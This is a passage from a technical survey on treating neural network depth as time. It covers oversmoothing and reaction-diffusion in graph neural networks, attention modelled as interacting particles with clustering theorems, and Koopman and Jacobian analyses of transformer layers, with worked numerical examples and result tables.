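The measurements also bear on the two conditions for a continuous limit. A short Euler step passes a disturbance on almost unchanged, so the layer's own contribution should be a small part of the Jacobian. In Llama, the ratio of the two sizes is 0.96 near the start and 0.52 near the end, neither of which is small. Neighbouring layers don't look like near-copies either. In the late layers, the directions to which a layer is most sensitive overlap considerably with the directions of its own strongest output. If the next layer were nearly the same,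 its most sensitive directions would overlap with that output about as much, but the overlap is close to chance. The untrained OLMo already shows this mismatch, as expected if each layer starts from independent random weights.

These results describe how the processing unfolds. Seven surviving directions limit how many independent small changes can reach the output, but we can't tell from the number what any of them represents. Fernando and Guitchounts computed each table for a single token, so their analysis leaves out interactions between tokens and can't be used to trace an answer back to an earlier word.

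*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, November 2026) comes closer to addressing content. It uses an idea from the 1930s that even a complicated system looks linear if we track suitable functions of its state instead of the state itself. This may require infinitely many functions, so Kayal and Dashti fitted the simplest version, a single matrix that maps the state at any layer to the state at the next. They fitted one matrix for each of 57 school and university subjects, using 100 exam questions per subject. The matrix's modes are patterns of activity that it only rescales or rotates.

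In Qwen2.5-3B, the table predicted the next layer's state with an average error of about 18 per cent. But the state changes so little at most layers that predicting no change also comes fairly close. On five subjects where Kayal and Dashti compared the two, the table's error was 19.0 per cent and the no-change prediction's was 24.5 per cent. The table fitted closely in the middle of the network, but it failed completely at the first layer and did poorly at the last. It also received the true state before every prediction, so errors could not build up as they would in a forecast through all the layers.

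The modes do carry information about a text's subject, but they don't explain how the model arrives at an answer. For 72 per cent of subjects, the subject with the most similar modes belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24 per cent by chance. The modes for computer security and econometrics were close to those for machine learning, which may mean that the model handles quantitative subjects in a similar way. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that the average hidden state of each subject, which involves no dynamics, might reveal the same groups, and that they didn't alter any modes to see whether the model depends on them.

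Jacobs, Fel and colleagues introduced the name "dynamical interpretability" in their study of image models, *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025). Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their layers fall into a few consecutive blocks, and the layers within a block act much like one layer applied repeatedly. This is closer to a fixed law of motion than anything Cohen and colleagues found in convolutional networks, but the abrupt changes between blocks rule out a single smooth flow from input to output.

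Across the layers, the direction of each token's state settles towards an attractor, a state that draws in others nearby, and tends to correct itself along the way. Part of the evidence is that the similarity between a token's direction at each layer and its direction at the last layer levels off near 1 before the end. The final value of 1 is uninformative because it compares the last layer with itself. The attractors differ by image class, which links the motion to content, but they don't show which patches or features sent a particular image to its attractor. In the late layers, the tokens move together in a small number of directions and draw slightly closer to one another.

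*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) tests whether the changes in Llama 3.1 8B's internal state from layer to layer are enough to judge an answer, as they should be if this motion holds the essentials of the computation. The model reads a multiple-choice science question with each possible answer in turn, and a separate detector, trained on the model's internal states, picks the answer most likely to be correct. A detector given only the changes between layers was right 62.2 per cent of the time. A simple probe of the state at one middle layer, with no information about motion, reached 68.6 per cent, and a detector given both the motion and the location of the states reached about 74 per cent.

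Most of the gain came from very coarse information. The motion detector's score rose to 73.8 per cent in a single run when its input included which of 128 learned regions the final state of the answer fell into. A motion detector four times as wide did not close the gap, so the extra accuracy isn't merely due to size.

The paper concludes that motion does not fully determine the computation, and differential equations give a reason to expect this. In dz/dt = G(z, t), the state determines the motion, but many different states can have the same motion, just as walkers in different towns can have the same speed and heading. The finding is therefore compatible with treating depth as time, but it counts against explanations that report only a state's speed and direction. The detector doesn't explain content either. It detects signs that an answer is correct without identifying the units, weights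 or words that made the model favour it.

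## Diffusion and reaction in graph neural networks

The nodes of a graph neural network have neighbours from the start, unlike hidden units, which do not gain neighbours when depth is treated as time. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. The edges come with the data, so renumbering the nodes does not change which ones are neighbours. Each node starts with a list of numbers, which might record which words a paper contains. The network typically trains on the correct labels of some nodes, such as the papers' topics, and then has to label the others.

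### Averaging over neighbours

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) derives heat flow on a graph from temperature sensors in a building, with corridors as edges. Each sensor's temperature changes according to how much its neighbours' temperatures differ from its own:

rate of change at a node = α × sum over neighbours of (neighbour's value − own value)

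For nodes in a row, one time step of this equation is the diffusion rule for the rod.

The best-known graph network is the graph convolutional network (GCN), published by Kipf and Welling in 2017. In each layer, every node takes a weighted average of its own numbers and its neighbours'. A trained table of weights then mixes the numbers within each node, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Only the averaging is a diffusion step. *Rethinking Channel Charting* (2026) points out that the heat equation has fixed dynamics, whereas a GCN's trained weights change what each layer does.

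Suppose two connected nodes hold +1 and −1, and each layer computes

new value = own value + 0.25 × (neighbour's value − own value)

The first node's value becomes 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5, and the second's becomes −0.5. Both values halve again with each further layer. After ten layers they are within 0.001 of zero, and the nodes are hard to tell apart. This loss of differences is called oversmoothing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) compares it to mixing paints until only one colour is left, and tokens in a transformer can lose their differences in a similar way.

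A larger graph has many patterns of difference between nodes, and they fade at different rates. Each pattern has a number μ between 0 and 2, and a layer with step size 0.25 multiplies the pattern by 1 − 0.25μ. The contrast between our two nodes has μ = 2, so each layer halves it. A contrast between two large groups with few edges between them might have μ = 0.05 and take about 55 layers to halve. A little averaging therefore helps, because it removes erratic differences between papers on the same topic long before it removes the difference between topics.

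In 2020, Oono and Suzuki added the trained weights to this account. *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing* (2025) explains that the distance from the fully smoothed state after l layers is at most proportional to (sλ)ˡ, where λ is a number below 1 that depends on the graph and s is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch the signal. If λ is 0.9 and s is 1, at most about 0.1 per cent of the initial distance remains after 64 layers. If s is 1.2 instead, sλ exceeds 1 and the theorem does not guarantee smoothing.

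### Adding a reaction

We can counteract the averaging with the reaction term a(1 − a²), which pushes positive values towards +1 and negative ones towards −1:

new value = own value + 0.25 × (neighbour's value − own value) + own value × (1 − own value²)

If the two nodes again start at +1 and −1, the first node's value goes to 0.5, 0.625, 0.693 and then 0.707, where it stays, and the second node's value is always the negative of the first. At 0.707, diffusion subtracts 0.354 per layer and the reaction adds 0.354.

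At half this strength or less, the reaction is too weak to counter diffusion, and the difference still vanishes. The reaction also separates nodes into two groups and erases the differences within each. For example, two nodes that start at 0.6 and 0.2 both end up at 1 if the steps are short enough. This grouping is useful if it matches the labels. *ACMP* (2022) uses this equation, known as the Allen-Cahn equation, for a graph network and also allows negative weights, which make neighbours repel each other.

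### Networks designed from the equations

*GRAND* (Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues, 2021) builds a graph neural network from the diffusion equation. An encoder converts each node's input into starting values, the diffusion equation runs on them for a chosen time, and a decoder predicts the node's label from the result. Attention weights set how strongly neighbours influence each other. In theory, values stay within the range of the starting values, and explicit Euler steps are stable if they are shorter than 1.

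On Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers in seven topics, the simplest version of GRAND was right 83.6 per cent of the time, against 81.5 per cent for a GCN. It also kept its accuracy as layers were added, while the GCN's fell by half after four layers. Yet pure diffusion should eventually even out the node features in GRAND too. Chamberlain and colleagues explain that the learned attention weights can nearly cut the graph into separate parts, each with its own resting state. They illustrated this with images of handwritten digits divided into patches. The learned weights mostly let patches mix within the digit or within the background, which preserved the digit's shape, whereas uniform diffusion blurred it. This effect could not have been predicted from the equation alone, because it depends on coefficients learned in training.

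In *GREAD*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried seven terms to counteract diffusion, including the Allen-Cahn reaction. In a 40-layer test on an artificial graph, the average squared difference between neighbours dropped almost to zero within five layers of a GCN. GRAND delayed the drop, and GREAD avoided it. Across nine datasets, the Allen-Cahn version averaged 73.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 for GRAND. The best version averaged 76.6, but its "reaction" is the neighbourhood average minus the average of those averages across the neighbourhood. A node's change therefore depends on other nodes, whereas a true reaction depends only on the node itself. At equal strength, this term and the diffusion term add up to diffusion applied twice, which is another form of smoothing. It would remove the difference between our two nodes in a single step of 0.25. With positive coefficients,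 patterns can grow only if the added term is stronger than diffusion, and even then only broad patterns can grow.

Eliasof, Haber and Treister (2023), in *Feature Transportation Improves Graph Neural Networks*, added advection, with learned weights that move information along edges in one direction. They predicted that diffusion could not gather values from several nodes into one, because it only spreads them, and that advection could. A small artificial test confirmed this. Their network, ADR-GNN, also showed no drop in accuracy from 2 to 64 layers on two citation datasets. They compared it with earlier designs on Cora and on two sets of linked Wikipedia pages, Squirrel and Chameleon, where neighbours usually have different labels:

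| Network | Cora | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.8% | 24.0% | 28.2% |
| GRAND (diffusion) | 87.4% | 40.1% | 54.7% |
| GREAD (best version) | 88.6% | 59.2% | 71.4% |
| ACMII (not derived from a PDE) | 88.3% | 67.4% | 74.8% |
| ADR-GNN (all three terms) | 89.4% | 72.5% | 79.9% |

Removing advection from ADR-GNN lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on Cora and 7.8 on Chameleon, which fits the idea that averaging is enough where neighbours are alike. The large gains may be inflated. Platonov and colleagues reported in 2023 that Squirrel and Chameleon contain many duplicate pages, which leak answers from the training data into the test set. ADR-GNN's reaction term is an ordinary trained layer that receives the node's original input at every step, and this repeated input alone can prevent complete smoothing.

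*Graph Neural Reaction Diffusion Models* (2024) replaces fixed reaction formulas with learned ones. *Graph Navier Stokes Networks* (2026) adds a velocity field and presents this as a new paradigm, although the survey *From Continuous Dynamics to Graph Neural Networks* (2023) had already covered networks that combine convection with diffusion.

Zhu, He and colleagues showed in *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (October 2026) how to calculate in advance which differences between nodes will survive. They start from a state in which all nodes have the same values, disturb it slightly, and calculate for each μ whether the disturbance grows or fades. If we apply this method to the activator and inhibitor from the earlier example of Turing's mechanism, then on a graph they would amplify patterns with μ between about 0.06 and 0.84 and damp all others. A graph of only two connected nodes has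 no pattern in that range, so its nodes would still become alike. The same reaction can therefore prevent oversmoothing on one graph and fail to prevent it on another.

Zhu and colleagues built one network that amplifies a band of patterns and another in which differences between nodes fade very slowly. In their tests on Squirrel, the slow-fading network reached 42.5 per cent accuracy, against 34.5 for GRAND, but some older designs did better on two citation datasets. They also tested networks on a grid of 90,000 nodes that held random noise. After 150 layers, a GCN had made the grid almost uniform, while the amplifying network had produced sharp patterns. These patterns carried no information because the input was noise, so a network can keep its nodes different without preserving their original differences.

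### Is oversmoothing the real problem?

The values at our two nodes would also halve at every layer if no edge joined the nodes and each layer multiplied its input by 0.5. This would produce the same curve without diffusion. Starting the nodes at 3 and 1 distinguishes the two explanations. After one layer, diffusion gives 2.5 and 1.5, which keeps the average at 2, whereas multiplying by 0.5 gives 1.5 and 0.5.

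Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, argue that researchers have often mistaken such shrinking for oversmoothing. They measured the differences between nodes in 128-layer networks after removing some of the operations. The differences vanished about as fast without averaging as they did in the full network, but faded far more slowly with averaging alone. In the full networks, all values fell to zero within the first few layers.

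Park and colleagues attribute much of this to the starting weights. Widely used software draws them from a range that is too narrow for ReLU, so the mean squared signal roughly halves at each layer. The training signal, which travels backwards through the layers, also fades, so the network can't learn. This vanishing gradient problem affects ordinary deep networks too, and it has standard remedies. With two of them, residual connections and batch normalisation (which rescales each hidden unit to a standard average and spread), GCNs kept a stable accuracy at up to 1,024 layers.

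In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave every node the same input, so that the graph was fully smoothed before the first layer. Trained GCNs still reached at least 91.3 per cent of their usual accuracy on all five datasets. They recovered because a GCN's averaging gives different results for nodes with many and few neighbours. Graph networks that use attention could not recover, because averaging identical values returns the same value.

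Theoretical work also supports the standard remedies. *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (2024) proves that either residual connections or normalization prevents a complete collapse in simplified networks. *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for residual connections under several broad families of weights. In the two-node example, if a residual connection makes each layer mix 90 per cent of the diffusion result with 10 per cent of the node's original value, the nodes settle near +0.18 and −0.18, without any reaction term. According to *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025), nobody has proved that collapse is inevitable under realistic training, and one earlier experiment found collapse only in networks with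 frozen weights.

Preventing oversmoothing does not make depth useful, however. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, tested GCNs and three designs meant to prevent it. One of them, GCNII, mixes each node's initial representation into every layer, as in the example above:

| Dataset | Network | 2 layers | 8 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1% | 36.0% | 31.9% |
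| Cora | GCNII | 76.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 75.5% | 73.5% | 18.1% |
| CiteSeer | GCNII | 76.0% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 41.5% | 18.7% | 14.6% |
| Roman-Empire | GCNII | 56.9% | 61.0% | 58.0% |

GCNII still works at 64 layers, but the extra layers improve it little. Kormann and colleagues suspect that most nodes many steps away are irrelevant to the label, so deeper networks mix in useless information. On Roman-Empire, the GCN's accuracy fell before its nodes became similar, which is evidence against oversmoothing as the cause of the drop. GCNII's stability doesn't show which explanation is right, because restoring the original input protects a node against both smoothing and irrelevant information.

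Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, defend the older diagnosis. They argue that the usual measures, which add up differences between neighbours, miss oversmoothing in networks of about 10 layers, where accuracy already drops. They propose measuring how many independent patterns the representations contain. Three nodes that hold (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−3, −6) are far apart, but the second number is always twice the first, so they contain only one independent pattern. In the paper's tests, such measures detected oversmoothing consistently. Kormann and colleagues saw something compatible in their trained GCNs, where representations grew larger but pointed in increasingly similar directions.

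The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "oversmoothing" means. Averaging does remove differences between nodes, as the equation predicts, but a drop in accuracy with depth is not evidence that averaging caused it. Park and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test because it removes the averaging, and the differences still vanished in their networks.

### Why a node got its label

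If GRAND labels a paper on genetic algorithms as one on neural networks, the paper's citations are a reasonable place to look for the error, because diffusion moved its representation towards those of its neighbours. But diffusion does this to every paper in the collection, including those that GRAND labelled correctly.

In the simplest version of GRAND, the attention weights stay fixed while the equation runs, so we can calculate exactly how much each node contributed to the final state of any other. In the two-node example, after two diffusion steps each node's state is 62.5 per cent its own starting value and 37.5 per cent its neighbour's. In GRAND, these shares depend on the learned attention weights. The same calculation works for any linear update, whether or not it resembles diffusion. The shares don't show which words in a cited paper mattered, because the encoder and decoder that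 handle the words are outside the equation.

*A charge-preserving method for solving graph neural diffusion networks* (2023) suggests that symmetries and conserved quantities can make such networks more explainable. In our two-node example, the sum stays constant. A conserved quantity is a useful check on the whole computation, but many different sets of labels are compatible with the same sum.

The equation explains more when the node values are physical quantities. *PiGRAND* (2026) applies graph diffusion to the flow of heat in 3D printing, so its equation can help explain a hot spot in terms of how heat moves. To explain the misfiled paper's label, we would have to delete a citation or a word, run the network again and see whether the label changes.

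## Attention as a system of interacting particles

Attention also averages over neighbours, but the transformer computes a new graph for each text. The other half of each layer, the feedforward block, processes each token separately. Attention therefore loosely resembles diffusion, and the feedforward block a reaction.

### Diffusion between tokens, reaction within them

*A Unified Geometric Field Theory Framework for Transformers* (Shi, Zhu and Liu, 2025) treats the list of numbers at position x in the text after t layers as a field u(x, t). One layer is then one step of a reaction-diffusion equation.

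The feedforward block meets the definition of a reaction term. But with enough hidden units it can approximate almost any function of a token's numbers, so calling it a reaction term rules out very few of the functions it might compute.

When heat diffuses along a rod, one point gains the heat that its neighbour loses, so the total stays the same. Ordinary attention doesn't generally conserve the total of the tokens' values. Suppose token A has the value 1 and gives a weight of 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to token B, while B has the value 0 and weights both tokens equally. After averaging, A has the value 0.9 and B has 0.5, so the total has risen from 1 to 1.4. In models that generate text, influence also runs only one way, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A variant called Sinkhorn attention conserves the total by making the weights each token gives add up to one,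 and likewise the weights it receives. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (Castin, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that found diffusive behaviour in a limiting case of this variant.

The weights are also only part of attention. The layer multiplies the average by a trained table, the value matrix, before adding it to the token. Take two tokens at (2, 1) and (2, −1), each with a weight of 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other, so that the averages are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The outcome depends on the sign of the value matrix:

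| Value matrix | New tokens | Gap (2 before) | Angle (53° before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiplies by 0.5 | (3, 1.25) and (3, −1.25) | 2.5 | 45° |
| multiplies by −0.5 | (1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75) | 1.5 | 74° |

A positive value matrix moves the tokens further apart but makes their directions more alike, and a negative one does the reverse. Castin and colleagues solved a similar case for infinitely many tokens distributed in a bell curve. When the value matrix multiplies by −0.4, the distribution shrinks towards a point. When it multiplies by 0.1, a distribution with a starting variance of 1 becomes infinitely wide after five units of time. Layer normalisation prevents this growth in real transformers by rescaling each token to a standard size, so the angle between tokens is usually a better measure of their difference than the distance. A trained value matrix can stretch some directions and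 reverse others, so attention may smooth one aspect of the tokens while sharpening another.

### Tokens as points on a sphere

A more precise model keeps attention and normalisation and drops almost everything else. The mathematicians Borjan Geshkovski, Cyril Letrouit, Yury Polyanskiy and Philippe Rigollet developed it in two 2023 papers, *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* and *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. The second paper adds normalisation.

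A token's numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions. If normalisation gives every token a length of 1, all the points lie on the surface of a sphere, and only their directions differ. For tokens xᵢ and xⱼ, the product xᵢ·xⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them. The attention that token i pays to token j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

where β sets how sharply attention favours similar tokens. With β at 0, a token attends to all tokens equally. Each token then moves towards the weighted average of the others:

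dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here t is depth, with one layer roughly one unit of time, and P removes the part of the pull that would change the token's length. In a real transformer, trained query and key matrices transform the tokens before they are compared, and a value matrix transforms the average. The basic model omits all three, which is equivalent to setting them to the identity in every layer. It also has no feedforward block and only one attention head per layer, while real layers have many. It treats depth as continuous time, although trained weights often don't meet the conditions that justify this.

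With very many tokens, we can follow their density ρ on the sphere and ignore individual tokens. The density obeys a mean-field equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρ v) = 0

The term ∇·(ρ v) measures the net flow of tokens out of each small region, where v is the velocity a token there would have under the pull of all the others. This is advection, with a velocity that depends on the whole field, and it includes no diffusion or reaction. A feedforward block would add to v, because it moves each token to a new place on the sphere, so what Shi and colleagues call reaction is transport in this equation. Lu and colleagues, who first described transformers as particle systems in 2019, accordingly compared them with convection-diffusion equations.

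When attention is very sharp, a token responds only to its closest neighbours and moves to where they are densest. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) explains that a formal calculation then turns the equation for the token density ρ into a heat equation running backwards, so peaks in the density grow instead of flattening. This is compatible with the diffusion reading because the two equations concern different spaces. When the temperatures along a rod even out, a histogram of those temperatures narrows to a spike. The field of Shi and colleagues corresponds to the temperatures and ρ to the histogram, so as tokens become more alike, the field gets smoother and ρ gets sharper. The claim that attention is diffusion therefore has a definite meaning only once we say which space the field occupies.

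The mean-field equation is exact only for infinitely many tokens. For randomly placed tokens, the classical bound on its error grows exponentially with depth and, in high dimensions, shrinks extremely slowly as the number of tokens increases. If each token is represented by 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, halving the bound would take about 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ times as many tokens. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound does not guarantee that the equation is accurate for texts of realistic length.

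### Two tokens on a circle

With two numbers per token, the sphere becomes a circle. If φ is the angle between two tokens, the equation of motion reduces to

dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ)))

The right side is negative for every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the tokens always draw together. With β at 0, a right angle shrinks to about 40 degrees after one unit of time, 15 after two and 6 after three. With sharper attention, each token at first attends almost entirely to itself, and the approach takes much longer:

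| β | Time to go from 90° to 40° |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | about 1,100 |

At β = 10, a network with 100 layers would bring the tokens only about half a degree closer together. They would eventually meet, but only after more layers than any network has.

### Clustering theorems

The same thing happens with any number of tokens. In three or more dimensions and for any β of at least 0, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at a single point. Rigollet traces this theorem to work on synchronisation from 2017, with later refinements, and reports that a 2025 proof closed the remaining gap for the circle. The argument uses an energy,

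E = (1/2β) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

which never decreases as the tokens move and is largest when they coincide. The tokens can also rest in other arrangements, for instance at two opposite points, but these are as unstable as a pencil balanced on its tip.

How fast the tokens gather depends on where they start and how the network normalises them. They converge exponentially if they all start in one hemisphere, as random tokens almost surely do when there are no more of them than dimensions. Close to the end, 1 minus the cosine between tokens falls like e^(−2t) if the network normalises tokens after each attention step, as the sphere model does. It falls like 1/t² if the network normalises only the inputs to attention, as GPT and Llama models do. After ten units of time, these values are about two billionths and one hundredth, apart from constant factors.

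For infinitely many tokens, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, proved exponential convergence to a single cluster only for small β and for starting densities that lean at least slightly to one side. The theorem cannot hold for every β, because they constructed an equilibrium with more than one cluster at β = 100.

The theorems about intermediate stages are more relevant to real networks. Tokens that start in several well-separated groups first contract within each group, in a time proportional to β. The groups then persist for a time that grows exponentially with β, and afterwards merge pair by pair. The energy rises in steps, with a long flat stretch between mergers. Researchers have also calculated how many groups first form from a nearly uniform density by finding which ripples grow fastest, much as they calculate the spacing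 of Turing's stripes. The number is proportional to the square root of β, so attention that is four times as sharp produces about twice as many groups.

One result applies directly to long texts. Suppose that every pair among n tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ, and let β = γ log n. Rigollet reports that, as n grows, a single attention layer makes all directions the same if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ) and leaves them unchanged if γ is above it. With 1,000 tokens and ρ at 0.5, the threshold is 2. At γ = 1, a token puts 3 per cent of its attention on itself and spreads the rest over the other tokens, which pulls it towards their average. At γ = 3, it puts 97 per cent on itself. Attention selects a limited set of relevant tokens only near the threshold. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, scale attention with the logarithm of the text's length. The theory gives a reason for this choice,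 but it doesn't account for what particular tokens mean.

### When tokens stay apart

Small changes to the assumptions can prevent the tokens from collapsing to one point. In text generators, the first token attends only to itself, and the value matrix moves it toward the direction it stretches most, or toward the opposite direction. In 2024, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured that for a broad class of value matrices, all later tokens would also end at one of these two points. Yi (2026) disproves the conjecture in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*.

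In Yi's example, the value matrix multiplies a token's first number by 8 and its second by 3. Token 1 rests at (1, 0). Token 2 sits at (−0.8, 0.6), 143 degrees away, and puts one third of its attention on token 1 and two thirds on itself. The total pull on it is

1/3 × (8, 0) + 2/3 × (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This is exactly twice the token's own position, so it would only lengthen the token, and normalisation cancels that. A token that starts nearby returns to the same place. In Yi's simulations, 38 per cent of random starts ended in such an arrangement. Yi also constructed three stable clusters at least 90 degrees apart. These clusters are permanent, unlike the groups in the basic model, which eventually merge.

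Random weights have a similar effect. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave each layer its own random value matrix, as designers do before training. They proved that two tokens end up at either the same point or opposite points, and that whether opposite points can attract them depends on β and the number of dimensions. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) examines a model in which tokens can't attend to themselves, and finds resting states that range from a few large clusters to many tiny ones.

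Adding a feedforward block doesn't necessarily keep tokens apart. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) studies a block with fixed weights alongside attention that repels. Alone, this attention can spread tokens evenly over the sphere. With the block, the resting states on a circle generally consist of finitely many points, so the block creates clusters but not complete collapse. For large β, a stable tight cluster can hold at most about 57 per cent of the tokens. Predicting whether tokens gather therefore requires the trained weights of both attention and the feedforward block.

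### Tokens in trained transformers

The best-known evidence comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, a 2019 language model that uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes. Geshkovski and colleagues fed it one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph and plotted the cosines between all pairs of tokens. The share of cosines near 1 kept growing through the 24th and final layer. When they applied the same layer up to 48 times, the clustering became stronger.

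This is in the predicted direction, but one paragraph is a small sample, and the most striking histograms come from depths beyond those the model was trained for. Cosines can also be high when no information has been lost. For example, the tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number, but they remain fully distinguishable by their second numbers. A fairer test would first remove the shared part, then compare the result with that of a network with random weights.

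Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner examined a wider range of pretrained models in 2024 and found that tokens do not inevitably become more similar. Whether they do depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix and of the matrix applied to its output. This agrees with the two-token example above, where the sign of the value matrix determined whether the angle shrank or grew. The vision transformers of Jacobs, Fel and colleagues are an intermediate case, since their tokens become only slightly more similar in the late layers.

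Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, tried to control the behaviour by constraining attention weights during training. They derived conditions under which attention without normalisation shrinks all tokens to zero, and other conditions under which tokens tend to grow without limit. They then trained language models and image classifiers under each constraint. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text:

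| Constraint | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.37 | 71.80% |
| Tokens shrink | 33.05 | 71.34% |
| Mixed | 32.78 | 71.60% |
| Tokens grow | 32.07 | 71.96% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that convergence harms performance, but by convergence they mean that tokens shrink towards zero, which differs from clustering on a sphere. In their growing case, tokens gather into a few groups that move in common directions, and Pham and colleagues observed similar groups in the deeper layers of complete models, including GPT-2. If anything, the small differences in the table suggest that some clustering in direction is better for performance than none.

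The theory comes closest to explaining individual outputs in a small classifier that Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua built in 2024 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They used an extreme form of attention, in which each token attends only to the tokens that match it best, and proved that the tokens settle into clusters determined by a few tokens called leaders. In the trained classifier, the leaders tended to be words that carry the review's meaning, and words with little meaning of their own gathered around them. Geshkovski and colleagues had earlier proved a related result for tokens that are single numbers, where at most three tokens capture the attention of nearly all the others.

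A reader can therefore see which words the classifier relied on, and the dynamics explain how those words came to dominate. But the researchers designed the classifier to be interpretable, so it shows what attention can do under favourable conditions. In a large model, many sets of attention weights work in parallel and feedforward blocks act at every layer, so a token that leads in one set of weights or one layer may have no influence in another.

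### Leaving the clusters in the last layers

Most of the clustering theorems take the weights as given. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, let training choose some of them. Their density equation is

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρ (attention pull + feedforward push)) = ε ∇²ρ

A true diffusion term appears on the right, but it comes from random noise that they add to each token, and attention remains a form of transport. Training adjusts the feedforward push to lower the loss at the last layer, and a penalty discourages large weights. In a deep network, the tokens then pass through three phases:

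1. In the first layers, attention gathers the tokens into a cluster. The feedforward block stays nearly idle, which keeps the penalty low.
2. In the middle layers, which make up most of the network, the tokens remain close to the clustered state.
3. In the last layers, the feedforward block can push the tokens out of the cluster, towards an arrangement with a lower loss.

The push comes late because a smaller push is then enough. If attention undid half of any displacement in each layer, a push made ten layers before the end would shrink to about a thousandth of its size by the final layer. Mathematicians call this behaviour a turnpike, because a driver on a long journey similarly stays on the motorway until near the destination.

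Isobe and colleagues prove two parts of this picture. For the best possible feedforward weights, the distance from the clustered state, measured by energy, is at most

C (e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

where T is the total depth and C and a are constants. This is tiny in the middle and allows larger values at both ends. An upper bound can't show that the tokens actually leave, so a second result covers the escape. If the tokens start in the clustered state with an inactive feedforward block, a single small training step can already move them away near the last layer. They don't leave if the clustered state gives the loss no reason to change.

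Simulations with 64 tokens on a circle connect the two results. In the reference setting, all 20 runs went through the three phases, with or without moderate noise. Making the network deeper lengthened the middle phase but did not change the width of the first and last phases. Strong noise weakened the clustering, and the escape depended on the target.

The model is much simpler than a real transformer. Its attention is not trained and uses the same symmetric matrix in every layer, and its feedforward block is also simplified. The main theorem assumes that the incoming tokens already lean towards a cluster and that the loss varies little compared with the penalty. Isobe and colleagues point to similar patterns in pretrained models, where engineers can remove many middle layers with little effect on performance and representations shift sharply near the last layer. They do not claim to explain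 these patterns and have not tested the mechanism in a pretrained transformer.

The result partly supports the particle model. Trained networks that separate their tokens at the end would no longer count against it, since attention could still explain why the tokens cluster first and separate late. This explains what a network tends to do, but the direction in which the tokens leave the cluster, and with it the output, comes from the trained feedforward weights and the loss. The attention equation alone doesn't determine that direction, since it is the same whether the network learns to translate or to sort reviews.

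Another difficulty is that training in this model involves only one distribution of input tokens. If a favourable and a hostile review enter the same network and both settle very close to the same cluster, the last layers apply the same weights to both and produce nearly the same output, so the classifier fails. A network that has to tell many texts apart must avoid this collapse. It could preserve the differences in several long-lived groups, with the content of the text deciding which tokens join which group, as in the classifier with leaders. To find out whether a language model does this, researchers would have to move single tokens between groups in its middle layers and check whether the answer changes as the grouping predicts.

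## Random drift and escape in generated text

In the mean-field equation for attention, the tokens of one text pull on each other. A simpler equation describes a particle that moves on its own, under a steady push and random knocks. A speck of dust sinking through water moves this way, since gravity pulls it down while water molecules knock it about. During a short time Δt, its position x changes by

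change in x = a(x) Δt + √(2D Δt) × ξ

Here a(x) is the push at position x, or drift, ξ is a random number drawn afresh from a bell curve at every step, and D sets the strength of the knocks. For very short steps, this becomes the Langevin equation. It can't predict the path of one speck, but the density P(x, t) of a great many specks follows a PDE, the Fokker-Planck equation:

∂P/∂t = −∂(aP)/∂x + D ∂²P/∂x²

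The first term on the right is advection and the second is diffusion. If a is constant, this is the equation for heat in a flowing fluid. If the push is a(x) = −kx, which points back towards zero and grows with distance, the specks settle into a bell curve with variance D/k, where the inward push balances the spreading.

To fit such an equation to a language model, researchers record the model's internal states as positions. The drift is the movement that the fitted rule predicts, and the noise is the remaining movement, which need not be random.

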